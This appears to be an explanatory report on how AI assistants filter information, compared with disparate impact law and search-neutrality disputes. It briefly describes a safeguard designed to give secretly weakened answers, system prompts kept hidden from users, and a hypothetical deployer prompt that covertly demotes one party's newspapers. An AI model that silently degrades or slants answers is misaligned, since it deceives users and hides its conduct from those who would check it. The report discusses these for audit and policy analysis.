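# Judging AI Information Filtering by Intent or by Effect

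## What AI assistants filter, and two ways to judge it

An AI assistant is a system that answers users' questions in ordinary prose. It is built on a language model, a program that learns from a large body of text to predict which words come next. Many people now ask assistants the questions they once typed into a search engine. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* that a search engine offers a list of sources, while an assistant gives a single answer and often names no source. Control over which information reaches people is called gatekeeping. Assistants exercise it by refusing some questions, leaving facts out of some answers, preferring some sources to others, and choosing one description over another.

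Every AI assistant filters information, and much of this filtering is uncontroversial. People who object to a filter tend to judge it either by what its designers intended or by how it affects users. These two approaches can lead to opposite verdicts on the same assistant.

At least two parties may have shaped the answer. The developer trains the model, and the deployer offers it to users, often with its own instructions and filters. One company can be both. Anthropic, for example, trains the Claude models and runs the Claude app. If a bank builds a customer-service assistant on Claude, Anthropic is the developer and the bank is the deployer.

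### Where the filtering happens

Filtering begins with the text a model learns from. Developers collect hundreds of millions of documents, mostly from the web, and use software to discard some. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, mentions deduplication and classification among its methods. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information for another model. Filters can also remove a chosen subject. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered training documents through a series of rules and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to produce a model that durably lacked knowledge related to biological threats. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), unwanted passages often appear inside harmless documents,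 so a filter that discards whole documents also loses good text.

The developer controls this stage, along with whoever compiled any existing collections the developer used. Users can't see the filtering. If a filter removed every account of some event, the assistant has less information about it, and its answers don't show that anything was removed.

Next the developer trains the raw model to behave as an assistant. In a common method, paid raters compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict those marks, then adjusts the first until its answers score well. If raters tend to prefer guarded answers about abortion, the assistant becomes guarded about abortion. Some developers publish the rules they are training towards. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for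 model behaviour. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, gives the order of authority as OpenAI first, then the "developer" (a business building on OpenAI's model, which this report calls a deployer), then the user. Users can read such rules but cannot see the raters' choices. The rules are also an imperfect guide to conduct, because models commonly fail to follow them, as *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) observes.

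The system prompt comes later and is much easier to change. It contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The deployer writes it, or the developer does for its own app, and adding one sentence can alter every answer within hours. Some companies publish their system prompts, but most platforms instruct the model to conceal them. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), which includes a survey of 109 people about system prompts, describes the prompts as largely opaque to users.

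Many assistants also send a query to a search service or a database, receive a batch of documents and write the answer from some of them. The deployer picks the database, the search service orders the results, and the model chooses among what it receives. The model's choice is not even-handed. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave twelve models pairs of news stories with the same content attributed to different outlets and asked which showed higher journalistic standards. Several models, especially the larger ones, kept choosing the same outlets. Two models built on the same base but trained differently afterwards favoured markedly different outlets, which suggests that this later training has a considerable effect on how models rank sources. Users may see the sources the assistant cites, but not the ones it passed over.

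Finally, separate classifiers may check the user's request, the draft answer or both, and block what they flag. According to Dai and colleagues, outside research on ChatGPT suggests that users see an answer only if the model produces it and OpenAI's moderation filter lets it through. Whoever runs the service controls this stage and decides how much to disclose. When a classifier on Claude Fable 5 detects certain biology or cybersecurity topics, the app passes the request to another model and tells the user. A business calling the model through its programming interface instead gets a block and a stated reason.

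Anthropic had first planned a less open method for requests aimed at building frontier language models. Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a blog, quoted the original system card, which said the safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and would make the model less effective. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers protested, and by 11 June 2026, two days after the date on the card, Anthropic had replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible switch to another model. The new safeguard had the same subject and purpose, but Fable 5 no longer gave secretly weakened answers, and the app told users which other model had handled the request.

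These stages are hard to tell apart from outside. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, used a rule of thumb: they attributed error messages and word-for-word repeated denials to a separate filter, and refusals that vary in wording to training. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, proves that no such rule can be certain. Let P(w) be the probability that a model gives to w as the next word. Before the system picks a word, its operator can add a bonus or penalty s(w), multiplied by a strength λ, to each word's raw score. The probability of w in the answer the user receives is then proportional to P(w)·exp(λ·s(w)). If the operator wants a different set of probabilities, Q(w), setting s(w) = (1/λ)·log(Q(w)/P(w)) turns the exponential into Q(w)/P(w). P(w) then cancels and the system produces exactly Q, provided Q includes no word to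 which the model gives zero probability. A second model that learned Q in training, with no adjustment on top, would give answers with the same probabilities.

A tester who has only the answers therefore cannot tell whether a slant came from training or from a later adjustment, and often cannot tell whether the developer or the deployer is responsible. The proof shows what is possible, not how often companies do this. It also covers only the answers, and Camargo allows that timing measurements or access to internal probabilities could reveal more.

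The stage at which filtering happens also affects how widely it applies. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, note that a filter in a company's serving software affects only that company's service. A restriction trained into the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, is copied along with the model.

### The forms that withholding takes

Five forms cover most of what a user may meet.

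- Refusal: the assistant openly declines. GPT-5 would not repeat Wikipedia's article on the "Weinstein effect" and gave as its reason that the allegations in it could be defamatory, Dai and colleagues report.
- Deflection: the assistant replies without giving what the user asked for. In the same audit, the Chinese company DeepSeek's model received a passage about Taiwan to repeat and produced its own text calling Taiwan an "inalienable part of China".
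- Omission: the assistant answers and leaves relevant facts out. A Chinese model's answer about internet censorship in China did not mention the Great Firewall, the state's system for blocking foreign websites, as Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, found.
- Ranking: the assistant puts some sources above others. Of two equivalent news stories, it picks the one with the favoured outlet's name on it.
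- Framing: the assistant chooses the wording or the emphasis. It can describe one and the same regulation as a safeguard for consumers or as a burden on business, to take Camargo's example.

The boundaries between these kinds of filtering are not always sharp. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes rewording the same information from making some aspects more salient than others, and the second becomes omission when an aspect is left out entirely. Fabrication goes beyond all five kinds because it hides the truth by replacing it with a falsehood. One model's response to Pan and Xu described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Chinese Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

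Refusal is the only form of filtering that is obvious to the user. Liu and colleagues observe that anyone can find and count the posts a social network deletes, but only the person who receives a refusal sees it. One form of filtering can also replace another. In the same experiments, non-compliance shifted from refusal towards deflection when the requests were in Chinese, so counting only refusals would have made the Chinese-language restrictions look milder than they were.

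Researchers do not agree on when to call any of this censorship. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) makes motive part of the definition, using the word only for refusals that come from political filtering and not for those that come from safety rules. Noels and colleagues go by what the assistant did, calling open refusal "hard censorship" and silent omission "soft censorship". They add in a footnote that they do not require censorship to be deliberate, because outsiders often cannot establish intention.

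### The intent standard and the effect standard

That disagreement over a word is also a disagreement over how to assign fault. Under the intent standard, an auditor finds fault only if someone designed the filtering for a forbidden purpose, so deliberate filtering is not enough. Anthropic deliberately designed its biology classifiers to block content, but an auditor applying a rule against political favouritism would find no fault with them, because hindering weapon-makers is not a purpose the rule forbids.

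Under the effect standard, an auditor can find fault with the results of filtering, whatever its designers intended. The auditor needs a baseline, which is the answer or treatment to compare with the assistant's actual behaviour. Most versions of the standard let the operator defend a harmful result by giving a good enough reason for it. In American discrimination law, the intent standard resembles disparate treatment, which is treating people differently on purpose because of a trait such as race or sex, and the effect standard resembles disparate impact, which is disproportionate harm from a rule that looks neutral.

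Purpose and effect can each be present or absent, which gives four cases. The table applies when the operator has no accepted justification for a harmful effect.

| Case | Intent standard | Effect standard |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden purpose, harmful effect | Fault | Fault |
| Forbidden purpose, no harmful effect | Fault | No fault |
| No forbidden purpose, harmful effect | No fault | Fault |
| Neither | No fault | No fault |

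China's rules on generative AI are a nearly pure case of filtering with both a purpose and an effect. The purpose is public, since the rules require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and keep out content that the state regards as subversive. Chinese law makes this filtering a duty, and its purpose would be forbidden only under a rule that protects political information. The effect can also be measured. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics in Chinese, and the Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, compared with less than 3% for the others. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, which is evidence against the idea that the Chinese models were merely weaker. However, the study is observational, and Pan and Xu caution that it does not establish that the regulations caused the refusals.

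An attempt to filter information can have no effect, because instructions to a model often fail. Khan and colleagues, whose purpose was harmless, told models to disregard their preferences among news sources, and the models largely went on as before. Suppose instead that a deployer writes a system prompt telling its assistant to place one party's newspapers last, and the ranking does not change. An auditor applying the intent standard would find a violation in the text of the prompt, while one applying the effect standard would find none because no user received a different answer.

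There is good evidence of unintended effects from the earliest stage, when training data is filtered. Murray-Rust and colleagues recount that the makers of C4, a collection of web text, set out to remove harmful content, and their filter stripped out African-American English and text about LGBTQ people. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) later audited four training-data filters and three classifiers of the kind used to guard a running assistant. All three classifiers, and a filter that works from a list of sexual words, flagged sentences mentioning transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as sentences mentioning people who are not transgender. Human readers would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. That figure rests on two linguistics students who read 500 sentences, so it is weaker than the flag rates, which come from tens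 of thousands. Nothing in the audit suggests that anyone wanted the disparity, so the inquiry would end there under the intent standard but continue under the effect standard.

Beam's developers removed duplicate documents from its training set to stop the model memorising them. This is probably a case of neither, and the same is true of most routine filtering, as far as anyone has shown.

Some real filters are hard to judge by intent. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched with a deliberately broad classifier because the alternative was to delay the model. Anthropic foresaw that the classifier would also block harmless questions from students and biologists, but this was not its aim. Legal tests differ on whether a foreseen effect counts as an intended one.

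### Who conducts an audit

An audit is a systematic check of a system against some standard, explicit or not. In AI research, the word usually means a black-box audit, in which the auditor varies the inputs under controlled conditions and records the outputs without access to the system's internal workings. Four kinds of auditor are likely to examine an assistant, and they differ in what they can demand to see.

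A regulator can compel cooperation with an audit and use it to enforce filtering as well as expose it. Pan and Xu, citing the Carnegie Endowment, report that specialist teams from China's internet regulator audited language models for compliance with the rules and looked for high rates of "appropriate" answers to politically sensitive questions.

A buyer can use the contract as leverage. In July 2025 the Trump administration announced that the federal government would contract only for models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". An agency that applies such a condition has a reason to test a model before signing, and it can ask the seller for documents the public would not get.

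Researchers usually have only a model's answers to judge it by. Dai and colleagues built a system that asks models every two weeks to repeat some 3,100 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics and records what they will not repeat. In September 2025, it found that GPT-5 had gone from refusing none of the abortion pages to refusing a fifth of them, in the week Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion medication. OpenAI had announced no change of policy, and the researchers could only speculate about the reason.

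The company can see the discarded documents, the instructions to raters, the system prompt, the classifier's settings and the messages in which staff discussed them. It also chooses what to publish. Anthropic ran most of its tests of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in-house. It brought in outside evaluators for some and gave them different versions of the model, including ones not trained to decline harmful requests.

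## Disparate impact law: how a test based on outcomes works

American courts have judged employers by both intent and effect for more than fifty years. In a disparate treatment claim, a woman who was rejected for a job has to prove that her sex was a reason. In a disparate impact claim, she can challenge a job requirement because of its results, without proving that the employer meant to exclude women. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Supreme Court considered Alabama's minimum height and weight for prison guards, which ruled out about 41% of American women and fewer than 1% of men. The state had to show that guards needed to be that size, and it offered no evidence.

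### The three steps of an impact claim

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress wrote the procedure for disparate impact claims into the statute in 1991, and *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes it. Lawyers call the procedure burden shifting because one side's proof obliges the other to justify itself.

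1. The claimant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. A lopsided workforce is not enough. If the employer uses a written test and an interview, the claimant generally has to say which of them did the damage.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity".
3. An employer that manages this can still lose, if another practice would have met its needs with a smaller disparity and it refused to adopt that practice.

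How big must a disparity be? In 1978 federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule. A group's selection rate is the number of its members whom the employer hired divided by the number who applied. The agencies compared that rate with the rate of the most successful group:

impact ratio = (selection rate of the group) ÷ (highest selection rate of any group)

They generally took a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

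Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a warehouse, which hires 60 of the men and 30 of the women. The selection rates are 60% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 0.5. The warehouse would have had to hire 48 women to reach 0.8. If the women can trace the gap to a lifting test, the warehouse must show that the job requires lifting the weights used in the test. Even if the warehouse shows this, the women can still win by pointing to a different test that picks equally good workers and passes more women, if the warehouse turned that test down. The different test might let applicants use the trolleys the staff use.

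The ratio has two weaknesses that matter later for AI assistants. First, it ignores sample size. If the warehouse had hired six of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio would still be 0.5, but luck could easily explain the gap. It would be about 1.3 standard errors, compared with 4.3 for a hundred applicants of each sex, and courts commonly look for two or more. Second, the ratio compares acceptance rates, so it can miss a large difference in rejection rates. An employer that accepts 98% of men and 90% of women has a ratio of 0.92 and passes, although it rejects women five times as often.

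### What the Supreme Court decided about intent

The effect standard began with *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company had openly kept Black workers at a North Carolina plant in its lowest-paid department. When Title VII took effect, the company began to require a high school diploma or passing scores on two aptitude tests for the better jobs. In North Carolina, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. The lower courts had found no discriminatory purpose behind the requirements. The Supreme Court left that finding in place but ruled against the company because Title VII also covers practices "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Duke Power had no evidence that the requirements measured ability to do the work, and employees who had never met them were doing it well.

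Five years later the Court declined to read the same standard into the Constitution. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C. had failed a verbal test about four times as often as white applicants. The Court held that a violation of equal protection requires a discriminatory purpose, so a disproportionate effect is not enough by itself. The justices feared that a rule based on effect alone would endanger many tax, welfare and licensing laws that burden the poor more. They left it to legislatures to go further by statute.

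In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Court held that an official acts with discriminatory purpose only if they choose a course at least partly "because of" its harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. By this definition, Anthropic did not intend its biology classifier's effect on students.

*Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) concerned Alabama's decision to give its driving test only in English. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. The Court read the statute itself as covering only intentional discrimination. The Justice Department's regulations under Title VI also covered effects, but the Court held that private people could not sue to enforce them, which left enforcement to federal agencies.

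In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a Dallas non-profit complained that a state agency had steered tax credits for low-income housing into Black neighbourhoods and away from white suburbs. The Court held by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act covers discriminatory effects as well as intent, but it set limits on such claims. *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Nixon Peabody, describes these limits as safeguards against "abusive" claims. A claimant must tie the disparity to a policy of the defendant, and statistics alone are not enough. The defendant has leeway to explain the interest the policy serves.

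Innocent motives did not protect Duke Power from liability under a statute, but they would have protected a police department sued under the Constitution.

### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". That December the Justice Department removed liability for effects from its Title VI regulations after more than fifty years, according to Cooley's *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement* (2025). LeadingAge's *HHS eliminates disparate impact provisions from Title VI regulations* (2026) reports that the health department did the same in July 2026, with immediate effect and without asking for public comment. *Sandoval* had already ended private suits over effects under Title VI, so by giving up their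 own power to act, the two departments have ended nearly all enforcement against effects under their Title VI rules.

The law is less settled for credit. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule, effective on 21 July, stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that the old rule had much the same three parts as Title VII's test. The new rule still forbids lenders to use a neutral-looking criterion as a stand-in for race or sex. The National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes theirs as the second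 suit against the rule. No federal appeals court seems to have directly decided whether the credit statute covers effects, so a court may still rule against the Bureau.

The housing department, HUD, cannot remove disparate impact liability from the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court has held that the Act includes it. In January 2026 HUD proposed to withdraw its own disparate impact regulations and leave the matter to the courts. In August it also proposed to remove disparate impact from its Title VI rules, and took comments for sixty days (HUD, 2026). Neither proposal was final at that point, but HUD's enforcement staff had already changed their approach. The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) reports that the department now gives priority to claims of intentional discrimination.

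### Colorado's law and xAI's lawsuit

Colorado had gone further than any other state in writing an effect standard for AI itself. Its Senate Bill 24-205, signed in May 2024, required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, those that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or something similarly important, to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination". The bill defined such discrimination to include unlawful differential treatment "or impact". Governor Jared Polis signed it but objected that discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct, while this one regulated results "regardless of intent". His description fits poorly with Title VII and the Fair Housing Act, which also allow liability for discriminatory effects without proof of intent.

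Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok assistant, sued in April 2026, before the law took effect. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) has four main grounds:

- Free speech. xAI regards its choices in designing Grok as expression, and argues that the law would force it to change Grok's answers to suit the state's views on fairness.
- Interstate commerce. The law would apply wherever a system affected one Colorado resident, even if all the work on it happened elsewhere.
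- Vagueness. xAI says that the law fails to define terms such as "historical discrimination" adequately.
- Equal protection. The law exempted discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", which xAI calls a preference written into law.

The speech argument has the widest consequences for information filtering. If an assistant's answers are its developer's speech, a state that penalises the pattern of those answers has to justify regulating speech. Colorado's law as written did not regulate answers that broadly, since most of it applied only where a system's output contributed to a decision about a particular person. The Justice Department (2026) joined the suit on xAI's side and made the equal protection argument, objecting to both the exemption and the duty to prevent unintentional impact.

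Colorado then repealed the law before it applied. Senate Bill 26-189, signed on 14 May 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the bill drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and leaves the state's existing discrimination laws to govern automated decisions. Companies must mainly tell people when such a system influences a decision about them, explain a bad outcome and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a federal proposal of July 2026 still used the repealed law as an example.

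xAI's case is dormant but alive. The order that paused it in April, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), also covers any replacement law. Colorado may not start enforcement until two weeks after the court rules on a request from xAI for a preliminary injunction, and xAI has 28 days to make that request once the state adopts its final rules. The docket showed no such request by mid-November.

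### What survives, and Mobley v. Workday

Because an agency cannot repeal a statute by rewriting its regulations, workers can still bring impact claims under Title VII, and tenants and mortgage applicants can still bring them under the Fair Housing Act. State law also remains. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and health care (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

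The best-known case applying these surviving claims to software is *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California. Workday sells employers tools that screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through them and got none. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination and let the impact claims go ahead. She reasoned that employers had handed part of their hiring to Workday, which could therefore be liable as their agent. In May 2025 she allowed applicants aged forty and over to join the age claim as a group, without deciding whether the software discriminates.

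The agency ruling is relevant to AI assistants because Judge Lin looked beyond the company that advertised the job to the company that built the filter. A bank that runs a customer-service assistant on another company's model may face the same question about who is responsible for a refusal. But the reasoning applies only if the bank has delegated a task that the law already regulates, and answering general questions is not such a task.

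### The argument over effect tests

Supporters say that motives are easier to hide than results. The majority in *Inclusive Communities* valued impact claims partly because they can reach disguised prejudice and prejudice of which the decision-maker is unaware. The argument is stronger for software, because it is harder to say whose intention would count. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* asks whether, when a system discriminates, it would be that of the people whose past decisions make up the training data, the engineers who chose the data, or the users. The system's outcomes can still be measured. Legislators seem to agree, since more than 80% of the 75 federal and state bills on AI discrimination that the chapter surveys regulate outputs.

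Lenders' records are the usual evidence that an effects test is needed. Rouzer cites a report finding that applicants of colour are refused mortgages more often than white applicants, regardless of credit score, income or loan size. Rouzer writes for an organisation that represents the plaintiffs, and the figures do not show why lenders refused those applicants. Under an effects test, that uncertainty is a reason to make the lender explain the refusals, whereas it usually ends a case under an intent test.

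The main objection to an effects test is that it makes firms count people by race. HUD reasons that an organisation cannot know whether it is at risk until it has analysed its results by race, and that once it finds a gap, the safest course is to adjust its decisions until the gap closes. But HUD reads the Equal Protection Clause as forbidding such adjustments, so "the law seems to both forbid and require the same conduct". The Justice Department argued in Colorado that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance", and the mortgage bankers are making the same argument in New Jersey.

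The facts of *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) best support this objection. New Haven gave its firefighters an exam for promotion, and Black and Hispanic candidates qualified at about half the rate of white candidates, the same 0.5 ratio as in the warehouse example. Fearing an impact claim, the city threw out the results and promoted nobody. A group of mostly white firefighters sued, and the Court held that the city had intentionally discriminated against them. An employer may take such a step only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise lose an impact case, and a statistical gap alone is not enough.

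An employer can avoid quotas by replacing a bad test with a better one for everybody, which is the purpose of the third step. Title VII has expressly banned adjusting test scores by race since 1991, and in *Inclusive Communities* the Supreme Court warned judges against remedies that set racial targets. HUD's argument is mostly about what liability "encourages" or "may lead" firms to do, and HUD gives no count of firms that have responded with quotas.

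The worry is harder to dismiss with algorithms, however, because adding a layer of software to rebalance an output is easier than rewriting an exam. In 2022 the government sued Meta because its systems showed housing adverts for majority-Black areas disproportionately to Black users, and those for majority-white areas to white users. Meta settled by adding a second algorithm that adjusts who sees an advert so that the audience better resembles everyone eligible to see it. The government had alleged intentional discrimination, so an intent standard can lead to the same remedy.

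Other critics think the test is too weak. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) traced how a data-driven system can disadvantage a group without anyone meaning it to. Its designers may choose a goal that already favours one group, learn from biased past decisions, sample some people poorly, or use details that happen to track race. Barocas and Selbst, who wrote the paper, doubted that Title VII would catch much of this, because an employer whose model predicts something it may legitimately care about already has most of a business-necessity defence. This criticism conflicts with HUD's complaint. A court that accepts any accurate prediction as necessity will seldom rule against a firm, but one that demands more gives firms more reason to watch their racial totals.

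Venable expects the retreat to lead some lenders outside housing to scale back testing for disparities, because a written analysis could help someone sue them. A firm that fears only intent claims has less reason to look for disparities, and its findings may be evidence that it knew about them.

### Carrying the test over to an assistant's answers

Existing law will seldom apply directly to an assistant. Title VII covers employment, and the Fair Housing Act covers housing. Colorado's new statute excludes natural-language systems used only to provide information (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The most likely exception is a case like Meta's, which involved filtering information about homes. An assistant that steers Black users towards certain neighbourhoods would be in a similar legal position. Where these laws don't apply, an auditor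 can still use the disparate impact test, but the result has no legal force.

The closest equivalent to a selection rate is an answer rate, the share of requests that get the information asked for. Like other success rates, it can make a large difference look small. In Dai and colleagues' audit, GPT-5's answer rate on the abortion pages fell from 100% to roughly 80%. Most people would call that a large change, but the ratio is about 0.8, on the edge of passing the four-fifths rule. Comparing refusal rates can instead make small differences look large, since three refusals in a thousand is triple the rate of one in a thousand. Omissions are even harder to measure. An employer either hires an applicant or does not, but an answer can contain four of six relevant facts, and somebody has to decide which six were relevant.

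An auditor must also decide whose rate to measure. The group could be the people asking, the people whom the answers describe, or the publishers whom the assistant cites. Discrimination statutes mostly protect a person who seeks something, such as a job or a flat, which suggests measuring by the people asking. Yet the clearest disparity found so far, in Stranisci and colleagues' audit, concerns transgender people as the subjects of answers. Measuring by user is also difficult because an assistant's operator usually does not know a user's race, though it does know the language of the question. Language was also the issue in *Sandoval*, where the claimant argued that an English-only test discriminated by national origin. An auditor could ask the same questions in English and in Spanish and compare the answer rates without knowing anything about the users.

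Many complaints about assistants concern politics, which disparate impact law mostly does not cover. Title VII's list of protected traits does not include political opinion, and neither do the lists for housing and credit. Congress built those lists around groups that employers, landlords and lenders had long shut out. Impact is also harder to test for political opinion than for race, because people change their opinions, hold them in degrees, and rarely state them before asking a question, so an auditor has no settled group to count. The District of Columbia is a partial exception. Its human rights law protects political affiliation, meaning support for a party, and covers practices with discriminatory effects, but a user would still have to show that an assistant is a service the law covers. Religion is a protected trait almost everywhere, so the law might apply to a filter that blocked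 one side's arguments about abortion, but only where the believers were seeking a job, a home or some other service that the statute covers.

Measuring political effects would also create the quota problem. An assistant that refuses 2% of questions from one side and 6% from the other could equalize the rates by refusing 6% of both. New Haven did much the same when it promoted nobody. The assistant could also relax a rule for only one side's questions, but that would fix a disparate impact through disparate treatment based on opinion.

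Necessity is the most useful part of the test to borrow. Preventing help with biological weapons is a strong reason for a filter, and so is obeying a court order. Avoiding controversy is a weaker reason, because it would justify silence on almost any subject that matters. The filter must also serve the reason given for it, and Duke Power's requirements failed on this point. The filters in Stranisci's audit would fail in the same way if most of what they flagged was harmless. Barocas and Selbst's warning also applies, because a classifier trained to spot breaches of a company's policy will predict breaches whether or not the policy is sound.

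Anthropic's switch from a hidden safeguard to a visible one in Fable 5 illustrates the third step, since the change kept the same aim and burdened users less. Critics could propose that alternative because Anthropic had disclosed the hidden safeguard. In a lawsuit, a claimant can demand records of the options a company tested and rejected, but an outside auditor who sees only the assistant's answers has to guess what those options were.

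## Search neutrality disputes: how regulators judged ranking

Discrimination law protects people seeking a job, a home or a loan, so it does little for websites that a search engine has demoted. Their owners have mostly complained to competition authorities instead. Foundem, a British price-comparison site, was one of the first to do so. In 2006 its pages almost disappeared from Google's results, although they still ranked well on other search engines. In a 2009 *New York Times* article, its co-founder Adam Raff called for "search neutrality", the principle that search engines should rank pages by relevance alone.

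Google runs its own services, such as shopping, maps and flight search, that compete with websites it ranks. It can push a rival's link several pages down. It can also put its own service in a box at the top of the page, where the ordinary ranking does not apply. Competition lawyers call favouring one's own services self-preferencing.

### Grimmelmann's objection and the replies to it

Any search ranking favors some sites over others. If an engine sorts results for "running shoes" by price, discount shops come first. If it counts links from other websites, famous brands come first, and if it rewards detailed reviews, magazines do. Whichever method it uses, some sites will land on the second page, and their owners can call the result biased.

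In *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2010), the American law professor James Grimmelmann examined eight principles that supporters of neutrality had proposed and argued that none gave a regulator a workable rule. A rule against sudden losses of traffic would freeze the rankings, since one site can rise only if another falls. A rule that engines must rank by relevance would be hard to enforce because people who type the same words want different things. Rankings are based on guesses about what they want, and a regulator who corrected them would be guessing too. Full disclosure of the algorithm would help spammers manipulate it. A ban on self-interested ranking could hurt users, because someone who types an address probably wants a map, and the engine's own map is the quickest to show. Grimmelmann thought that neutrality mostly protected websites, when the purpose of search is to serve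 the people searching.

One reply is that a regulator can charge a search engine with favouritism without a theory of the perfect ranking. Suppose an engine demotes price-comparison sites because they copy most of their text from shops, but exempts its own comparison service, which does the same. The demotion may be good policy, but the exemption is still unequal treatment, and an investigator can establish it by comparing two services that do the same job.

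*Measuring Bias in "Organic" Web Search* (2011), by Benjamin Edelman and Benjamin Lockwood, compared Google's results with those of other search engines to test whether Google favoured its own services. Google's unpaid results linked to Google's services more than three times as often as other engines' results did. That gap alone does not prove favouritism, because people who choose Google may like its services more. For some searches, however, users clicked a lower listing more often than the Google service in first place, which is hard to explain if Google ranked results by what users wanted. This click evidence covers only selected searches, and Edelman had done paid work for Microsoft, which owns a rival search engine.

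In *Federal Search Commission?* (2008), Oren Bracha and Frank Pasquale suggested that officials could examine a ranking algorithm in confidence, which would keep its details from spammers.

This supports a narrow duty of equal treatment, but not a general duty of neutrality. Grimmelmann's map example still counts against the narrower duty, since users may lose a convenience if a search engine treats every map service alike. American and European authorities disagreed about how much weight to give that convenience.

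### Two inquiries into similar conduct

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, investigated Google's search practices in 2011 and 2012. It examined whether Google had displayed its own content in boxes, and changed its algorithm in ways that demoted specialised sites, primarily to exclude competitors or to improve its product. In January 2013 the FTC concluded that Google had mainly meant to improve its results, and that any harm to rivals was "incidental to that purpose". It relied on data about what users clicked, and on the fact that competing search engines had made similar changes. *Google comes out all but in the clear* (The Next Web, 2013) quotes the agency as saying the evidence did not show that Google had displayed its own content "without legitimate justification".

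The FTC treated product improvement both as evidence of an innocent purpose and as a justification in its own right. It accepted that some rivals may have lost sales, but it regarded such losses as a normal result of competition. It did not want to second-guess a product's design when the company had a plausible reason for it, backed by evidence. The FTC's published reasoning had no equivalent to the step in Title VII under which an employer with a good reason can still lose if it refused a less harmful alternative.

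Google's motives were probably mixed. In 2015 the FTC accidentally released part of a 2012 staff memo, which described a company trying to provide "the best user experience" while also using tactics that harmed many specialised competitors. The staff called the ranking issue a close question and advised against suing over it. *Statement of Chairwoman Edith Ramirez, and Commissioners Julie Brill and Maureen Ohlhausen* says that the memo was only a fraction of the agency's analysis, and that all five commissioners had agreed there was no legal basis for action over search. The decision still has little value as a precedent, because the FTC (2013) warned in its closing letter against reading the closure as a finding that Google had broken no law.

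The European Commission reached the opposite result in *Google Shopping*. In June 2017 it fined Google €2.42 billion, a record at the time, for abusing its dominant position in search (Heimann 2024, *The End of the Google Shopping Saga*). Google had placed its own price-comparison service at or near the top of its results, with pictures and prices. It had also applied demotion algorithms to rival services but not to its own.

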